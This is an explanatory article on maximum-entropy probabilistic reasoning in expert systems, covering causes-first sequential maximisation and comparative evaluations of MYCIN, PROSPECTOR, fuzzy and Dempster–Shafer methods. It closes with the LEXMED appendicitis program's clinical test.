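1. No rule has A as its conclusion, so P(A) is 0.5.
2. No rule has B as its conclusion, so each combination of A and B gets 0.25.
3. Clyde stays at home if both of the others attend, so A & B & ¬C gets the whole 0.25 for that combination. Each of the other three combinations splits equally between C and ¬C.

The table compares the result with ordinary maximum entropy and with the result of putting Clyde's decision first by mistake.

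| | All at once | Causes first | Clyde first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A & B & C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A & B & ¬C | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Each of the three other atoms with C | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Each of the three other atoms with ¬C | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| P(A) | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| P(B given A) | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

Taking the causes first gives the same distribution as counting policies. Its entropy is 1.906, lower than the 1.946 for ordinary maximum entropy, because it includes information about which propositions are the causes, which is not in the rule. The last column shows that the wrong order can be worse than no order, since it makes A and B more strongly dependent.

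Lukasiewicz proved that if the tables are complete, the sequential method gives the network's own distribution for every Bayesian network, not just trees. At each step, the total entropy is the entropy of the earlier variables, which is fixed, plus the average uncertainty about the new variable once the earlier ones are known. That uncertainty is greatest when the new variable depends on the earlier ones only through its direct causes, which is what the network assumes. Any ordering that puts causes before effects therefore gives the same distribution.

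In the alarm example, the sequential method sets P(B|A) to 0.5 whatever the value of u. The daughter's reliability no longer affects the alarm, which is correct. But P(B|¬A) is also 0.5, so the program still treats the alarm as useless for detecting burglars. Knowing that burglaries set off alarms gives the direction of the influence, but Holmes still has to supply a number for its strength.

He could supply a range instead, because the sequential method also accepts bounds. It handles each row of each table separately and picks the most even split that the bounds allow. For a probability between 0.8 and 1, it picks 0.8. These choices can add up. In one of Lukasiewicz's examples, the bounds allow a conditional probability two steps down the network to lie between 0.63 and 0.84, and the method picks 0.64. An expert who gives a cautious range may get an answer close to one end of it, and would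 do better to state a best estimate.

The causal order applies only to stage one. In stage two, information about an effect must be able to change the probabilities of its causes, or the program could not diagnose anything. If Clyde comes to the party, conditioning the causes-first prior on that fact lowers P(A) from 0.5 to 1/3. If he doesn't, P(A) rises to 0.6. The prior gives these outcomes probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8, so the expected value of P(A) is still 0.5.

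### An argument from separate mechanisms

Janzing credits the same idea to a 2006 paper by Sun, Janzing and Schölkopf, but admits that they had supported it only by showing that it gives plausible results in examples. One example has a continuous cause and a yes-or-no effect, such as blood pressure and stroke. Suppose a program is given the average and spread of the cause and how it varies with the effect. Ordinary maximum entropy makes the cause a mixture of two bell curves, one for each value of the effect. Maximising the entropy of the cause first gives it a single bell curve, and the probability of the effect then rises or falls smoothly with the cause. The single curve is more natural, since we would not expect blood pressure to have two peaks just because it can lead to a stroke.

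Janzing's justification for the method starts from the principle of independent mechanisms. Under this principle, one process determines the cause, another determines how the effect follows from it, and neither adapts to the other. Suppose we know only which pairs of cause and effect can occur. By default, Janzing splits this information into two parts. The cause must have at least one possible effect, and the mechanism must assign a possible effect to every such cause. This rules out an agent who allows mechanisms that would assign an impossible effect to some of these causes, but prevents those mechanisms and causes from occurring together.

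If every cause and every mechanism is equally likely at first, conditioning on the two parts separately gives the causes-first distribution. For the party, this is the same calculation as counting Clyde's policies. Hunter assumed that the rule concerned only the mechanism, whereas Janzing's split also applies to unlabelled information. To extend the result to averages and probabilities, Janzing applies the same counting to long sequences of cases. He first treats all sequences of causes that could satisfy the constraints as equally likely. Then, for each of these, he treats all sequences of effects that fit it as equally likely. Nearly all the probability goes to sequences with frequencies close to those of sequential maximum entropy. Treating all fitting pairs of sequences as equally likely would instead give ordinary maximum entropy.

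The argument depends on the constraint coming from a mechanism. Janzing suggests checking whether the constraint is simple to describe but excludes all but a tiny fraction of the possibilities, in which case chance is an unlikely explanation. For example, if all the particles of a gas are in one part of a room, there is probably a wall. This test doesn't help with the party, because an evening picked at random has a 7 in 8 chance of satisfying Clyde's rule. For a rule that weak, the expert has to tell the program whether the rule describes a mechanism.

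Larger causal graphs raise further problems. Janzing considers two variables with no arrow between them, each equal to 1 or −1, that are constrained to always have the same value. The first step gives each value of the first variable a probability of 0.5. The second variable must then be independent of the first and also always equal to it, which is impossible. The graph and the constraint can both hold only if both variables are always 1 or both are always −1, and the information gives no reason to prefer either case. Janzing also notes that the order of the variables is not always unique, which can matter when constraints link variables with no arrow between them.

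Ordinary medical rules can lead to a similar failure. Let diseases A and B both cause symptom C, with P(C|A) = 0.9 and P(C|B) = 0.2. Taking the causes first gives each disease a probability of 0.5 and makes them independent, so 25% of patients have both. But the rules then imply that only 5% of patients have A without the symptom and 10% have B with it. Everyone with both diseases belongs to one of these groups, so at most 15% can have both, and the last step has no solution. If each disease affects only 10% of patients, the conflict disappears, because 1% then have both and the rules allow up to 3%.

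Lukasiewicz's theorems avoid such conflicts by requiring every rule to specify the values of all direct causes of its conclusion. A rule that specifies only A does not meet this requirement if B is also a direct cause. The expert must therefore state rules for every combination of causes or accept that the program may find no answer.

### Causal rules and interventions

A program that respects causal order can also predict what happens when someone intervenes. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* uses smoking and matches to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. Smokers are more likely than others to carry matches, so seeing matches in someone's pocket is evidence that he smokes, but putting them there does not make him a smoker. The joint distribution of smoking and matches is not enough to distinguish observing from intervening, because it doesn't include which one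 causes the other.

Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*, connect this to Aristotle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. We can infer that the planets are near from the fact that they do not twinkle, but their nearness explains the lack of twinkling, not the reverse. Eelink and colleagues compare ordinary entropy maximisation to any valid inference, and maximisation along the causal order to an inference that also explains its conclusion. They argue that we can predict the effects of interventions only if we know why.

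Suppose Clyde breaks his leg and cannot go to the party. We model this by deleting his policy and setting C to false. Under ordinary maximum entropy, P(A) then rises from 0.429 to 0.5, as if the accident had encouraged Al to attend. In the causes-first distribution, P(A) stays at 0.5.

*How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* applies the same idea to probabilistic logic programs, which combine if–then rules with probabilities. In its main example, Anna hears the doorbell with probability 2/3 and Kilian, independently, with probability 3/4. Anyone who hears it answers the door unless the other does. If both hear it, each is equally likely to answer, so Anna answers with probability 5/12. A further rule is that if Anna answers, one of two visitors, Lukas or Martina, will eat a bar of chocolate.

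An established interpretation of such programs makes all outcomes equally likely once it is determined who heard the bell. If both heard it, there are now three outcomes instead of two, and Anna answers in two of them. This raises her overall probability of answering from 5/12 to 1/2. The probability returns to 5/12 if Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, even though she decides this after someone has opened the door. The proposed alternative determines who answers before it considers the chocolate, so the probability is 5/12 in every case.

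The rules for Anna and Kilian also form a cycle, because whether each answers depends on whether the other does. No ordering can put causes before effects within a cycle. The proposed method therefore treats all the propositions in a cycle as one group, assigns their probabilities together, and follows the causal order only between groups.

Another example in the same paper is wrong. In this chain, clouds cause rain and rain makes the road wet, with P(cloudy) = 0.5, P(rain|cloudy) = 0.6 and P(rain|¬cloudy) = 0. These three probabilities determine the joint distribution of clouds and rain, so no further rule can change it. The paper nevertheless claims that adding the rules about the wet road changes it under ordinary maximum entropy. The chain is a tree with complete tables, so by Lukasiewicz's theorem ordinary maximum entropy gives the right answer for it.

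### What the expert has to add

All these repairs need a causal order as well as rules, and the order can't be determined from a rule's form. In the rule "given these symptoms, the chance of the disease is 40%", the condition is the effect and the conclusion is the cause. Lukasiewicz's method instead requires the probability of the symptoms given the disease. Janzing's version can use the rule as it stands if the expert states that the disease causes the symptoms.

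| | P(disease) | P(symptoms) | P(symptoms given disease) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum entropy | 0.451 | 0.495 | 0.440 |
| Disease first, then symptoms | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.385 |

Taking the disease first keeps its probability at 0.5, and the symptom probabilities adjust to fit the rule. This is the right direction of influence, but 0.5 is only a default, and no physician would accept it for most diseases. The causal order prevents a rule about an effect from distorting the probability of a cause, but the expert still needs to state the cause's base rate.

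Users also have to draw the arrows, which is work that SPIRIT was designed to spare them. This takes fewer judgements than filling in the probabilities, but some may be difficult. For example, two symptoms often occur together because a disease missing from the expert's list causes both. Neither symptom then causes the other, so neither belongs first. The expert can add the disease as a proposition, or have the program assign the probabilities of the two symptoms in a single step, as ordinary maximum entropy does.

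## Experiments with expert systems

In the second half of the 1980s, researchers used the two-stage procedure as the standard for testing the faster formulas in existing expert systems. Some formulas matched it closely on many problems, but most did badly on others, usually when several pieces of evidence bore on the same conclusion. These scores measure only agreement with the procedure, and testing accuracy about the world would require data on real outcomes.

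### Putting the systems on one scale

MYCIN's certainty factors describe changes in belief, so translating them into probabilities requires a prior. Wise and Henrion took the translation from the definitions of MYCIN's designers. If the probability of a proposition moves from p₀ to p₁, its certainty factor is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) for a rise, and (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ for a fall.

A factor of 1 means certainly true, −1 means certainly false, and 0 means no change. A rule's factor comes from the same formula, with P(C) as the old probability and P(C|A) as the new one. MYCIN's remaining formulas combine these factors.

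| Task | Resulting certainty factor |
|---|---|
| A and B | The smaller of the two factors |
| A or B | The larger of the two factors |
| Conclusion of a rule with condition A | The rule's factor times A's factor if A's is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Two rules with the same conclusion, both factors positive | x + y − xy |
| Two rules with the same conclusion, both factors negative | x + y + xy |
| Two rules with the same conclusion, opposite signs | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller factor, ignoring signs) |

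Fuzzy set theory, which assigns degrees of membership to vague categories such as "tall", also takes the smaller of two values for "and" and the larger for "or". Wise and Henrion treated these degrees as probabilities. The theory's formula for a rule multiplies the rule's strength by the probability of the condition, as if the conclusion were impossible when the condition is false.

An error of 0.4 is close to the largest possible if the right answer is 0.5, but not if it is 0.95. Wise and Henrion therefore rescaled the errors into a score of 1 for a perfect match, 0 for the average error of a random guess, and −1 for the largest possible error.

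### The reactor accidents

For their reactor example, Wise and Henrion took nine published rules, gave them strengths between 70% and 95%, and added two more for the 1% base rate of no accident and a 95% probability of exactly one accident. Besides the alarms and symptoms, the propositions covered four types of accident and four intermediate steps. They tested each type of accident separately, giving the alarms and symptoms that supported it a probability of 95% and all the others 5%.

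The table gives the average absolute error on the intermediate propositions in one test. The other three tests gave similar results.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Independence assumptions | 0.077 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.104 |
| MYCIN | 0.237 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.255 |
| Fuzzy set theory | 0.357 |

Fuzzy set theory reacted too strongly to the evidence, and so did MYCIN to a lesser degree. MYCIN had an advantage because it started from prior probabilities calculated in stage one, whereas fuzzy set theory uses no priors. Both methods did better on the final conclusions than on the intermediate steps, although one would expect errors to build up along a chain of rules. The average error of the independence assumptions rose from 0.077 on the intermediate steps to 0.344 on the conclusions, where it was higher than that of PROSPECTOR, MYCIN or fuzzy set theory.

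Dempster–Shafer theory measures the evidence for and against a proposition separately and can leave the rest uncommitted. In its best-known example, Fred says that the streets are not icy, and he speaks carefully 80% of the time. The theory assigns a belief of 0.8 to "not icy" and 0 to "icy", and leaves 0.2 uncommitted. Wise and Henrion pointed out that the 0.8 depends on Fred never being wrong when he speaks carefully. If there is any chance of an honest mistake, the belief in "not icy" drops to 0. The reactor rules all allowed exceptions of this kind, so the theory always returned the widest possible range and scored slightly worse than guessing.

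A user could avoid this by including honest mistakes in the 20%. Wise and Henrion conceded that the theory might deserve a fairer test, and they described their results as mainly illustrative because they had run only four tests on one rule set.

### Repairing half of MYCIN

Wise then tested 36 small rule sets that differed in depth, number of conditions per rule, and whether rules shared conditions or conclusions. The inputs took values near 0.05, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 in every combination, giving 16 to 256 trials per rule set. Wise computed the score as before, using squared errors.

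A system that treats conditions as independent given their conclusion had the highest worst-case score across the rule sets, 0.643, followed by MYCIN with 0.517. Wise also tested a "two-sided" version of MYCIN, with an obvious fault corrected, and its worst-case score was 0.011, barely better than guessing. The other systems did worse than guessing on at least some rule sets.

Wise corrected a fault in MYCIN's formula for rules. If A being true makes C more likely, then A being false must make C less likely. But when A becomes less likely, MYCIN leaves C at its prior probability, while the two-sided version lowers C's probability.

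Wise left a second fault uncorrected in the formula for "and". If the smaller factor belongs to A and is negative, the formula multiplies P(A & B) by the ratio of A's new probability to its old one. This applies Jeffrey's rule to A alone and ignores the evidence about B. In Wise's earlier example of two propositions that tend to exclude each other, data that lower the probability of each to 0.1 should lower the probability of their conjunction to 0.001, but MYCIN gives 0.022.

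The loss can be much larger. Suppose A and B are independent, with prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02. If we learn that B is true, P(A & B) should rise from 0.019 to 0.95. A's factor is 0 and B's is 1, so MYCIN takes the smaller value, 0, and leaves the probability at 0.019. Wise also reanalysed figures that MYCIN's designers had published alongside the correct probabilities, and found that the program's response averaged about 51% of what it should have been.

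The two faults can cancel each other out. If C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and no other rules apply, the maximum-entropy prior makes the four combinations of A and B equally likely.

| New P(A) | New P(B) | Correct P(C) | MYCIN | Two-sided MYCIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the strong evidence for A outweighs the weak evidence against B, so P(C) should rise from 0.25. Both versions discard the evidence for A. The two-sided version then lowers P(C) because of B, while MYCIN doesn't respond to negative evidence and leaves P(C) at 0.25, which is closer to the correct value. Wise calls these "canceling errors" and attributes the repair's poor result to its overreaction to mixed evidence.

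That can't be the whole explanation, because the repair clearly helps in the second row and has the smaller average squared error over all sixteen combinations of Wise's input values. Its three lowest scores came from single rules with three conditions and no stated probability for the conclusion when the conditions fail. For such a rule with a strength of 0.9, the maximum-entropy prior gives P(C) as 0.54, or 0.5 given that any condition is false. If the probability of one condition then drops to 0.05, the correct P(C) is between 0.50 and 0.52. MYCIN leaves it at 0.54, while the two-sided version lowers it to 0.16 if it applies the rule's full factor in reverse, as Wise's description suggests.

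The low score therefore results from a default in the answer key. A physician who lists three signs of a disease would probably expect the disease to be less likely when one is missing, and might prefer the two-sided version's response. The ranking reversed when two separate rules shared a conclusion, with MYCIN getting its lowest score and the two-sided version its highest, 0.997.

### Tests of the second stage alone

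PROSPECTOR asks the expert for P(C|E) and P(C|¬E), and also for the prior probabilities of the evidence E and the conclusion C. If a user gives E a new probability P′(E), the program calculates

P′(C) = P(C|¬E) + (P(C) − P(C|¬E)) × P′(E) / P(E)

when P′(E) is below P(E), and

P′(C) = P(C) + (P(C|E) − P(C)) × (P′(E) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

when it is above. These are two straight lines that meet at the prior. If the expert's four numbers are consistent, they form a single line, which is Jeffrey's rule, so PROSPECTOR is exact for one piece of evidence.

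PROSPECTOR can introduce errors when it combines several pieces of evidence. For evidence joined by "and", it uses the smallest of the probabilities, and for evidence joined by "or", the largest, as fuzzy set theory does. For separate pieces of evidence, it divides the odds of C after each piece by the prior odds, then multiplies the prior odds by all the resulting ratios.

Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (1986), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, tested these formulas on computer-generated networks with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They generated 800 networks, half with independent and half with associated evidence. In many of these, the evidence combined oddly. For example, one piece alone might support the conclusion while both together counted against it. PROSPECTOR's error on such networks often exceeded 0.50. Yadrick and colleagues regarded them as outside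 its intended use and kept only 139 of the 800. They then gave each piece of evidence five new probabilities from 0 to 1, which made 25 cases per network and 3,475 in all.

| Evidence | Networks | Average error | Largest error in a network, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66 | 0.014 | 0.055 |
| Associated | 73 | 0.022 | 0.083 |

The formula for separate evidence was the most accurate in 119 of the 139 networks, even though more than half of the networks had associated evidence. The errors in the table appear to come from whichever formula worked best for each network, but someone building a real system would have to choose a formula without knowing the right answers.

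PROSPECTOR did worst when the evidence had a strong effect on the conclusion, which is when a user most needs it. Yadrick and colleagues describe a case that resembles parts of PROSPECTOR's own networks for mineral exploration. Two independent pieces of evidence have prior probabilities of 1% and 2%, and the conclusion has a prior probability of 5%. The conclusion's probability rises to 60% with one piece of evidence, 70% with the other and 95% with both. If the user is certain of both, PROSPECTOR gives 98.5%, which is close to the correct 95%. If the user is 50% sure of each, it gives 84%, but the correct answer is 57%. PROSPECTOR multiplies the odds, which treats two half-certain reports almost as if they were two confirmations. But there is a 25% chance that neither piece of evidence is present, and in that case the conclusion has a probability of only 3%.

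These networks started as complete joint distributions, so stage one had no missing probabilities to fill in. The results therefore don't depend on whether maximum entropy is a good way to choose a prior, which makes them easier to accept than the reactor results. When the evidence is certain, the correct answers are those given by conditioning.

Builders of expert systems could still object that nobody gives such formulas the theoretically correct inputs, because in practice they adjust the numbers until the program works. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, tested the effect of such adjustment by fitting each method's parameters to the minimum cross-entropy answers. They used 109 random networks of the same size, again with 25 cases each. As a baseline they included a linear equation, which adds a fixed weight for each piece of evidence.

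| Method | Parameters | Average error (root mean square) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

Even with ideal tuning, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did no better than the linear equation, and they failed on the same networks. All three work well only if the effects of the evidence add up:

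P(C|both) = P(C|only E₁) + P(C|only E₂) − P(C|neither).

Each method's error was about 0.12 times the gap between the two sides. If a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 when neither warning sign is present, 0.2 with either one and 0.9 with both, the gap is 0.6 and the expected error is about 0.07. The independence model has a separate parameter for each of the four combinations of E₁ and E₂ being true or false, and it weights each parameter by the product of the corresponding new probabilities. It can therefore represent any interaction, and it is inaccurate only when the evidence is both uncertain and associated.

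Wise and colleagues tested only the formulas for separate evidence. They acknowledged that adding "and" and "or" rules might help MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, though this would require more parameters.

### Why independence models often score well

Independence models had the smallest errors on the intermediate steps in the reactor test, the best worst-case score in Wise's 36 rule sets, and the smallest errors after tuning. In the first two studies, this is partly because the reference answers often rest on the same assumptions. For example, when several rules share one conclusion, the reference answers also treat their conditions as independent given that conclusion. An independence model is therefore very unlikely to score badly on such rules, even if the conditions are actually dependent.

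The two approaches don't always agree, because maximum entropy can make independent causes of one effect dependent, as it did with Al and Bill. *Models vs. Inductive Inference for Dealing with Probabilistic Knowledge* (Dalkey, 1986) gives an example with two causes that each have probability 0.5. Their effect is certain if both are present, impossible if neither is, and has probability 0.5 if only one is. The causes occur together with probability 0.25 if they are independent, but maximum entropy lowers this to 0.17. If the causes really are unrelated, 0.25 is correct, but a program that gives this answer would be counted as wrong in a comparison with the two-stage procedure.

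Wise and Henrion argued that a system incurs losses when it departs from the procedure, but their experiments measured only the departures. To measure the losses, they would have needed to know what happened in each case, or at least the true distribution from which the cases came.

### Systems that people built

In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989) scored systems against actual outcomes, though in an invented domain. Sixty volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas learned to tell from temperature and pressure readings whether a fictitious machine was working. They practised until they were right about 85% of the time, close to the best possible. Each volunteer then used one of six methods to build a diagnostic program, with ten volunteers per method, and could test and adjust the program until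 satisfied. The methods included EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN without the medical rules, but not maximum entropy.

As in the example above, the machine broke down with probability 0.1 if both readings were normal, 0.2 if only one was high, and 0.9 if both were. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses in 30 test cases.

| Method | Readings agree | One high, one normal |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 |
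| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Independence model | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Linear equation | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Fuzzy set theory | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When the readings disagreed, a program that always answered "working" would have been right about 80% of the time. EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR programs usually diagnosed a breakdown instead, although their builders had been no more likely than the others to make that mistake during practice. Vaughan and colleagues traced the problem to the numbers the builders entered. For one high and one normal reading, the true probability of a breakdown was 0.2, but EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR builders entered values equivalent to between 0.59 and 0.81, and builders using the other methods entered values equivalent to between 0.33 and 0.50.

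A likely cause is the form of the rules. Of all machines with high pressure, 69% are broken, because high pressure usually comes with high temperature. A builder who writes a rule about pressure alone is right to enter something like 0.69, but the program applies that figure even when the temperature is normal. Users of the independence model assess each combination separately, so they could not make this mistake. A maximum-entropy program that accepts rules about single conditions would have the same problem, unless the expert also stated a rule for the combination.

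PROSPECTOR had been more accurate than fuzzy set theory and Dempster–Shafer theory in the reactor test, but here both beat it by a wide margin on mixed readings. The two studies tested different things. In the reactor study, Wise and Henrion used fixed conversions to translate the rules and data into each method's terms, whereas the volunteers could adjust their programs until the answers looked right. At least one volunteer built a very accurate program with each of the six methods, so the averages mainly show how easy the methods are to use. The domain was also tiny, and the volunteers had only practiced on a screen, which is a poor substitute for years of experience.

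### Maximum-entropy systems in medicine

Most of the evidence on SPIRIT's medical applications concerns whether its answers look reasonable. Its "blue baby" network gave diagnoses similar to those of the original network, but that compares one model with another. Rödder and Xu tried their rule base for Chinese medicine on one patient, who had a high fever and the signs of a condition called "real heat, false cold". The rule base gave a severe internal disease a probability of 0.87, which suggested further examination. Experts had estimated the rule strengths without statistics, and Rödder and Xu did not report what the patient turned out to have.

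LEXMED, a program for diagnosing appendicitis, has had a more serious test. The disease is hard to recognise, and up to about 20% of the appendices surgeons remove are healthy. In *Combining Data and Knowledge by MaxEnt-Optimization of Probability Distributions*, Ertel and Schramm (1999) describe how the program combines rules from a database of 15,000 patient records with rules from medical experts.

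The appendicitis expert system needs rules from both data and experts because its database contains only patients whose appendix was removed, and so gives no frequencies for people with harmless abdominal pain. About 400 rules come from the data and about 100 from experts and the medical literature. Together they constrain a joint distribution with more than 20 million atoms, and maximum entropy determines what the rules leave open. Most of the rules give the probability of a symptom for a known diagnosis. For example, 9% of patients with an inflamed appendix have a white blood cell count above 20,000. Such figures should vary less between hospitals than the probability of appendicitis given the symptom, which depends on how common the disease is among the patients who come in.

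The 14 Nothelfer Hospital in Weingarten, Germany, collected 185 new cases of suspected appendicitis for the test. Tissue samples confirmed the diagnosis in patients who had surgery, and staff telephoned those sent home to ask whether they had stayed well. At one setting, LEXMED identified 88% of the patients with appendicitis and 87% of those without it. If 28% of patients with suspected appendicitis have it, as in a separate series of 2,359 German patients, the program would identify 25 of the 28 with appendicitis in a group of 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 72. With only 185 cases, the two percentages could easily be off by several points.

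LEXMED did better at almost every setting than an established score that adds up points for each symptom. It also beat a linear score and a neural network, both fitted to LEXMED's database without the experts' rules, so the rules seem to have helped. The test doesn't isolate the contribution of maximum entropy, which would require a comparison with a program that completed the same 500 rules in another way.

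In *Computergestützte Entscheidungsfindung bei Akuter Appendizitis*, Harland used a database of more than 2,000 patients to compare LEXMED with a purpose-built program that applies Bayes' theorem. On its project page, *LEXMED*, Ravensburg-Weingarten University of Applied Sciences, which developed the program, describes the hospital's trial of a prototype since 1999 as successful.

The percentages from the hospital test also do not show whether LEXMED's probabilities are right. The program uses probabilities and costs to recommend a treatment. In a simplified choice between operating and sending the patient home, an unnecessary operation is 0.6 times as costly as a missed appendicitis under the setting above. Operating is the better choice if the probability of appendicitis exceeds 0.6/1.6, or 0.375.

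A faulty version of LEXMED that reported the square of each probability would rank the patients in the same order, so with a suitable cut-off it could still achieve the same 88% and 87%. But it would give 0.25 to a patient whose true probability was 0.5, and would recommend sending that patient home. To check for this kind of error, one would have to take the patients to whom LEXMED gave a probability of about 40% and count how many had appendicitis.
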